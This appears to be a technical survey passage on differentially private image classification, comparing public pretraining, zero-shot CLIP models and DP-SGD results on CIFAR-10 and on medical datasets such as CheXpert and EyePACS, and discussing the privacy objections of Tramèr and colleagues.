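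Park and colleagues took the idea of generating images further by training a diffusion model on only the 2,000 public images. The model learned to turn random noise into pictures step by step, and they used it to produce 50,000 artificial images. They pretrained a 16-layer Wide-ResNet on these and fine-tuned it on the private images with DP-SGD. The table shows how the accuracy at ε = 2 rose as they improved the pretraining.

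| Pretraining | Accuracy at ε = 2 |
|---|---|
| None | 64.0% |
| The 2,000 public images | 68.1% |
| 50,000 generated images | 75.1% |
| Generated images with random crops, flips and blanked-out patches | 84.9% |
| The same, with sharpness-aware training | 85.5% |

The largest gain came from randomly cropping, flipping and blanking out patches of the generated images, which restores some of the variety they lack. A diffusion model trained on so few examples produces realistic pictures with little variety. Park and colleagues found that, by a standard measure, 96% of the generated images looked like real CIFAR-10 images, but they covered only 16% of the real images' variety.

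Most of the final accuracy came from public pretraining. The network reached 80.7% before any private training. Training on the 48,000 private images then added less than 5 points at ε = 2 and 6.3 points at ε = 6. At ε = 0, the pretrained network was nearly as accurate as the 40-layer network that De and colleagues trained privately from scratch at ε = 8.

Good pretraining also made more elaborate uses of public images unnecessary. Nasr and colleagues had raised accuracy by about 3 points with DOPE-SGD, which uses the gradient from public images and adds noise only to the difference between that gradient and the private one. Park and colleagues found that DOPE-SGD gave no benefit at ε = 2 when combined with the improved pretraining (85.53%, compared with 85.48% for ordinary DP-SGD). Some DOPE-SGD runs fell to 10%, the accuracy of random guessing.

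The pretraining sample has to come from a suitable source, or the developer has to enlarge it. When Park and colleagues used ordinary pretraining on 2,000 images from CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2 was 50.7%, below the 64.0% they got starting from random weights. When they enlarged the CIFAR-100 sample with generated images, accuracy rose to 73.5%.

A small public sample of the target dataset can also supplement large-scale pretraining. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 2, a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet reached 71.4% accuracy after private fine-tuning alone. Training it on 2,000 public CIFAR-100 images before private fine-tuning raised accuracy to 77.0%, and using generated images raised it to 80.3%. For a larger transformer, the public images raised accuracy from 69.1% to 83.0%, and generating more images added only 0.1 percentage points.

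Ganesh and colleagues call pretraining by far the most effective use of a small public sample. But a developer with only 50 public images may gain more from using them to estimate curvature, as in Li and colleagues' natural gradient method (2026).

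## Whether the CIFAR-10 result carries over to sensitive data

Most of the evidence for public pretraining comes from CIFAR-10, whose images are not sensitive. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) questions whether this evidence applies to sensitive data. It objects that ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are too similar, that public web data can contain private information, and that large pretrained models may force people to send their data to someone else's servers. These objections are largely independent of one another.

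### How closely ImageNet matches CIFAR-10

All ten CIFAR-10 classes also appear among ImageNet's labels, so a network pretrained on ImageNet can recognize cats and airplanes before DP-SGD starts. Tramèr and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly adapts it to low-resolution pictures. De and colleagues removed even the difference in resolution by shrinking the ImageNet photographs to 32 × 32 pixels before pretraining. Deleting duplicate images doesn't answer Tramèr and colleagues' objection, because the two datasets would still show the same kinds of objects.

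CIFAR-10 resembles the public data used for pretraining, but sensitive data may not. Tramèr and colleagues describe two possible worlds. In "Transfermania", public data cover the sensitive tasks well, and a pretrained model needs little or no private training. In "Privacyland", the sensitive tasks have almost nothing in common with public data, and pretraining may help little. Experiments on CIFAR-10 can't show which of these describes a hospital's data.

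CIFAR-10 results are also hard to compare because different groups have pretrained on different public data, including CIFAR-100, ImageNet with and without labels, 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and a single specially designed image. A higher accuracy may come from better public features rather than a better private training method.

### Zero-shot accuracy

Some models can classify CIFAR-10 without using any of its training images. The best known is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Its image network and text network are trained together to match web pictures with their captions.

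1. Turn each class name into a short caption, such as "a photo of a cat", and run the captions through the text network.
2. Run the picture through the image network.
3. Choose the class whose caption produces the output most similar to the picture's.

Researchers call the resulting accuracy zero-shot accuracy. Adding or removing a private training image can't change the model, so the model satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0. The public leaderboard for private image classification lists such results under ε = 0 for this reason, according to its *FAQ*.

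One version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, has a zero-shot accuracy of 96.2% on CIFAR-10, and *EVA-CLIP-18B* (2024) reports 99.4% for a similar model with 18 billion weights. The 99.4% is higher than the accuracy of De and colleagues' pretrained network at ε = 8 (96.7%) and Panda and colleagues' linear probe at ε = 1 (99.0%). A developer could use either CLIP model without training on the private images, which means ε = 0. A similar score at ε = 1 is therefore weak evidence that a model learned anything from private training.

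The comparison is not entirely fair to De and colleagues, because CLIP's training set has 400 million pictures and ImageNet has 1.3 million. Measuring how much a network learned from the private images requires testing the same network before private training. Park and colleagues did this and found that private training at ε = 2 added less than 5 points. A zero-shot result also counts as ε = 0 only if the web data doesn't contain the private images, which is hard to check in a collection of that size.

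Zero-shot accuracy is much lower on PatchCamelyon, a medical dataset where the task is deciding whether a small image of lymph node tissue contains a tumour, and where random guessing is right half the time.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | PatchCamelyon |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-type ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-2B | 93.5% | 51.2% |
| EVA-01-CLIP-g/14 | 98.3% | 49.9% |
| EVA-02-CLIP-E/14+ | 99.3% | 64.4% |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | 99.4% | 65.2% |

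The first row comes from *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* (Thaker, Wu and colleagues, 2023), and the others from *EVA-CLIP-18B*. Even the largest model is far from usable on the tissue images, so we would learn much more about private learning from a private result there.

### Pretraining where zero-shot accuracy is poor

A model with poor zero-shot accuracy can still have useful features. Thaker and colleagues tested this with the ViT-B/32 model in the table, using PatchCamelyon and two satellite image datasets, fMoW and RESISC45. The model's zero-shot accuracy was 1.6% on fMoW, equal to random guessing among 62 classes, and 56.3% on RESISC45. They then compared private training from scratch, private fine-tuning and a private linear probe at ε from 0.3 to 5.

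Both uses of the pretrained features beat training from scratch on all three datasets. The largest reported gain was 67%, but on PatchCamelyon the linear probe added at most 4%. At small ε, training from scratch reached only about 10% accuracy on the satellite images.

These gains are large partly because the baselines are weak. Thaker and colleagues used batches of 32 throughout, which are very inefficient under DP-SGD. They also trained whole networks for at most 10 passes over the data, but linear probes for at least 1,000. Even without privacy, their RESISC45 network reached only 41.9% accuracy from scratch, compared with 93.6% after fine-tuning. Small batches may also explain why the probe beat full fine-tuning, which adds noise to far more weights.

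Their theory explains how public data can help with a task that those data don't contain. Suppose each image has 512 features and the private task is to predict a number from a weighted sum of them. A private method has to estimate 512 weights, and its error grows with the number of weights. If several public tasks show that all useful sets of weights are combinations of the same ten patterns, the private data only have to determine ten numbers. The right combination can be completely different from those in the public tasks, so the public data alone may be useless for the private task. But the weights for the private task must also be a combination of those ten patterns. If recognizing a tumour depends on a pattern that no public task uses, a method limited to the ten can't learn it.

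### Private information in public data

Tramèr and colleagues use the language model GPT-2 to show why unprotected pretraining data matter. GPT-2 had memorized a real man's phone number from a web page. If a company fine-tunes GPT-2 with differential privacy on its customers' messages, the fine-tuned model can still reveal that number. The company can nonetheless truthfully report ε = 0.1, because that guarantee covers only the messages. Tramèr and colleagues worry that such cases would damage trust in differential privacy, even where it covers all the data, as in a census.

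Image collections have the same problem. ImageNet includes pictures of children and nudity. CIFAR-10 itself comes from Tiny Images, which its creators withdrew after others found offensive pictures in it. LAION-5B, the source of the LAION-2B images that Thaker and colleagues' model used, went offline because it indexed child sexual abuse material.

Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) reply in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* that the lack of protection for pretraining data is not a major limitation, because developers can choose non-sensitive public images, which need not resemble the private ones. They add that developers should compile such data carefully. This is reasonable in principle, but their own public datasets were ImageNet-21k and JFT-4B, a collection of 4 billion web images.

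A developer could instead use only pictures whose subjects have agreed to let them be used in machine learning. Tramèr and colleagues support this if people understand the risk. Someone who shares data "to improve the product" may expect the company to see it but not realize that a model might reveal it to every other user. Licensed pictures solve less of the problem, because a photographer can license a picture without asking the people in it.

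Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether a carefully chosen collection would be large enough to pretrain a useful model. There is some reason for optimism, because CIFAR-10 results improved after pretraining on CIFAR-100, which is small, and on artificial images, which show no real people. Both gains were much smaller than the gain from ImageNet.

Another option is to protect the pretraining images too. Berrada and colleagues cite a general-purpose image model that Yaodong Yu and colleagues trained first on artificial pictures and then with DP-SGD on a large image collection. DP-SGD normally protects one record at a time, so a private fact that appeared in many images would still not be fully protected.

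### Sending data to a larger computer

Differential privacy limits what a trained model reveals about its training data, but it doesn't prevent the company running the model from seeing the images users submit. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the most accurate private ImageNet models had more than 250 million weights and needed over 100 billion operations per image. If a model is too large to run on a phone, users have to upload their pictures. Encryption that lets a server process images without seeing them is still far too slow for large models.

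Thaker and colleagues answer that a linear probe takes much less memory and computation to train than a whole network. But every new image still has to pass through the full pretrained network, so using a smaller network answers the objection more completely. At standard precision, the 36.5 million weights of De and colleagues' 28-layer network take up about 146 megabytes, which fits on a phone. The objection applies much more strongly to the 18-billion-weight model with the best zero-shot accuracy, which needs about 72 gigabytes at the same precision.

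### A benchmark of medical images

Mokhtari and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 methods on two medical datasets. CheXpert contains 224,316 chest X-rays from 64,540 patients, labelled for five conditions, such as an enlarged heart. EyePACS has 35,126 training photographs of retinas, graded from 0 to 4 for the severity of diabetic eye disease. Mokhtari and colleagues trained at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8 with no public data, with ImageNet, and with features from CLIP-type models. Each private run made 20 passes over the data in batches of 1,024. They tuned the clipping norm but left the learning rate at its default.

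They measured performance by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of sick patients a model correctly flags against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags. AUC is also the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The sick patient scores higher in three of the four sick-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%. Medical researchers often prefer AUC to accuracy because, if only 5% of patients are sick, calling everyone healthy gives 95% accuracy but an AUC of 50%.

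Mokhtari and colleagues report a zero-shot accuracy of 99.75% on CIFAR-10 for ViT-G/14, a large CLIP-type model, but this figure may be an AUC. The same number appears in their tables for a private classifier built on a smaller model, next to 94.57 in brackets. They don't label the pair, but it looks like an AUC followed by an accuracy.

On the medical data, the same model had a zero-shot AUC of 59.1% on CheXpert and 50.7% on EyePACS. The next table gives AUCs after training. The ScatterNet features are handcrafted, and the ViT-G/14 features come from a model pretrained on LAION-2B.

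| Private data | Model | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS | Wide-ResNet from scratch | 55.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% |
| EyePACS | Wide-ResNet pretrained on ImageNet | 69.3% | 80.8% | 83.6% |
| EyePACS | ScatterNet + small network | 63.7% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| EyePACS | ViT-G/14 features + small network | 65.5% | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| CheXpert | Wide-ResNet from scratch | 76.9% | 78.7% | 87.3% |
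| CheXpert | Wide-ResNet pretrained on ImageNet | 78.5% | 82.6% | 87.6% |
| CheXpert | ScatterNet + small network | 78.2% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| CheXpert | ViT-G/14 features + small network | 80.6% | 82.3% | 82.3% |

On EyePACS, ImageNet pretraining raises the Wide-ResNet's AUC by 13.9 points at ε = 1 and 23.1 at ε = 8, whereas on CIFAR-10 the gain shrinks as ε grows. Pretraining also adds 21.6 points without privacy, so much of the benefit on EyePACS has little to do with noise. The from-scratch network learned poorly even when trained without privacy, perhaps because the dataset is small.

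CheXpert looks more like CIFAR-10 in that pretraining helps private training more than ordinary training, but the gains are small: 1.6 points at ε = 1, 3.9 at ε = 8 and 0.3 without privacy. At ε = 1, handcrafted features do about as well as ImageNet pretraining. Mokhtari and colleagues also froze the pretrained Wide-ResNet and trained only a linear classifier on its features. At ε = 1, this gave an AUC of 75.0% on CheXpert, compared with 77.4% for a linear classifier on ScatterNet features. On EyePACS the pretrained features did better, with 67.7% against 59.8% for ScatterNet. ImageNet features evidently suit colour photographs of retinas better than X-rays.

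### Which CIFAR-10 techniques failed to transfer

Mokhtari and colleagues also tried De and colleagues' techniques one after another on ScatterNets and on frozen CLIP features at ε = 3, keeping a technique only if it helped. The table shows the results for the ScatterNet with a small network.

| Technique | CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | CheXpert (AUC) | EyePACS (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 79.2% | 57.1% |
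| Best normalization | 68.3% | 81.0% | 66.4% |
| Batches of 4,096 | 66.5% | 81.5% | 66.2% |
| Weight standardization | 69.0% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Several altered copies | 69.2% | 81.4% | 65.7% |
| Averaged weights | 68.1% | 82.2% | 66.7% |

Only normalization clearly helped on all three datasets. Larger batches and weight standardization helped on CheXpert but not on EyePACS. Training on altered copies of each image, which had added 7.2 points to De and colleagues' network, lowered the ScatterNet's AUC by 0.7 points on both medical datasets. With CLIP features, the copies usually helped slightly on CheXpert but not on EyePACS. Averaging the weights helped only sometimes.

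Large batches failed on EyePACS partly because the experiment allowed only 20 passes over the 35,126 images. With that limit, raising the batch size from 1,024 to 4,096 cuts the number of updates from about 690 to 170. When Mokhtari and colleagues allowed more passes, larger batches did help the ScatterNet.

The choice of models also matters. In these tests, the altered copies added only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 itself, so the change of data can't be the only reason the copies had little effect on medical images. De and colleagues developed their techniques for Wide-ResNets that learn all their features, but the tests covered only models with fixed features. It is still unknown whether the full recipe would help a Wide-ResNet learn from X-rays.

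The first table understates handcrafted features on CheXpert. Its ScatterNet figure at ε = 3 comes from a run without any of these techniques. Adding them raised the AUC from 79.2% to 82.2%, slightly above the best result with CLIP features in the same tests, 82.0%.

### Stronger results on chest X-rays

Berrada and colleagues set out to answer the objection about similar data and got much better results on CheXpert. They pretrained NFNet-F0, a convolutional network designed to work without batch normalization, on the 14 million photographs of ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned all its layers with DP-SGD. The AUC was 86.3% at ε = 1 and 89.2% at ε = 8, compared with 90.0% for the same network fine-tuned without privacy. The best published result without privacy, 93.0%, came from combining several models.

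The pattern was similar on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,000 chest X-rays, where the AUC was 76.4% at ε = 1, 79.5% at ε = 8 and 81.1% without privacy. Tramèr and colleagues accept these results as evidence for Transfermania, but note that Berrada and colleagues didn't train a network from scratch for comparison. Mokhtari and colleagues' from-scratch results on CheXpert, 76.9% and 78.7%, provide a rough baseline. They suggest that pretraining can add about 10 points on CheXpert, far more than the 1.6 to 3.9 points it added in Mokhtari and colleagues' own experiment.

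The following table compares the two pretrained models on CheXpert. The numbers of passes for Berrada and colleagues are calculated from their batch size and number of updates.

| | Mokhtari and colleagues | Berrada and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Public photographs | 1.3 million, at 32 × 32 pixels | 14 million, at 224 × 224 pixels |
| Weights in the network | 36.5 million | 72 million |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 4,096 |
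| Passes at ε = 1 | 20 | 7 |
| Passes at ε = 8 | 20 | 55 |
| AUC at ε = 1 | 78.5% | 86.3% |
| AUC at ε = 8 | 82.6% | 89.2% |
| AUC without privacy | 87.6% | 90.0% |

Similarity between public and private data can't explain much of this difference, because both groups pretrained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned on X-rays. A better network explains only part of it, because Berrada and colleagues lead by 2.4 points without privacy and by 6.6 points at ε = 8. Private training at that ε lowers their network's score by 0.7 points and the Wide-ResNet's by 5.0.

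Tuning is a likely reason. Berrada and colleagues used larger batches, trained longer at larger ε and averaged the weights, while Mokhtari and colleagues kept the same training length at every budget. Image size may also matter, because the Wide-ResNet learned its features from 32 × 32 pixel images and then applied them to 224 × 224 pixel X-rays. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

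More public data and a bigger model do not guarantee good results on sensitive data. The ViT-G/14 features come from about 2 billion pictures, yet the small network trained on them reached only 82.3% on CheXpert, with or without privacy. The frozen features seem to limit its performance. Berrada and colleagues also found that fine-tuning every layer worked much better than training only the last one on all their datasets except ImageNet, which closely resembles the pretraining data. Once a model is strong, a larger public dataset may add little. On the scene photographs of Places-365 at ε = 8, their network reached 56.6% accuracy after pretraining on ImageNet-21k and 58.2% after JFT-4B, which has nearly 300 times as many images.

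For CheXpert, Berrada and colleagues used the official test set, which has only 668 X-rays, and tuned on 234 others, so the 0.7-point drop from private training is probably within the margin of error. Mokhtari and colleagues list this result alongside their own but don't say which test images they used, so the two columns may not be strictly comparable.

### Patients and rare conditions

The stated ε for these X-ray models is per image, not per patient. Berrada and colleagues treated every X-ray as a separate example for simplicity, but CheXpert has about 3.5 X-rays per patient. By the standard rule for groups of records, someone with four X-rays in the training set has a guarantee of only 4ε, with a larger δ. That patient's ε would be 4 for a model trained at ε = 1 and 32 for one trained at ε = 8. CIFAR-10 experiments don't raise this problem because they treat each image as a separate record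 with no person attached.

An average AUC can also hide poor results for small groups. Berrada and colleagues compared private and non-private models on MIMIC-CXR across groups defined by age, sex and race, using 20 training runs of each. The private models at ε = 8 did not perform systematically worse on particular groups, though the differences varied more for small groups.

Rare classes were a bigger problem in their CIFAR-10 experiments. They removed 90% of the cat pictures from the training set, leaving about 500, and trained a network from scratch at ε = 8. Its overall accuracy was still about 75%, but it never labelled a test image as a cat. A rare disease could disappear from a private model's predictions in the same way, so a hospital would need to test the model on each condition separately.
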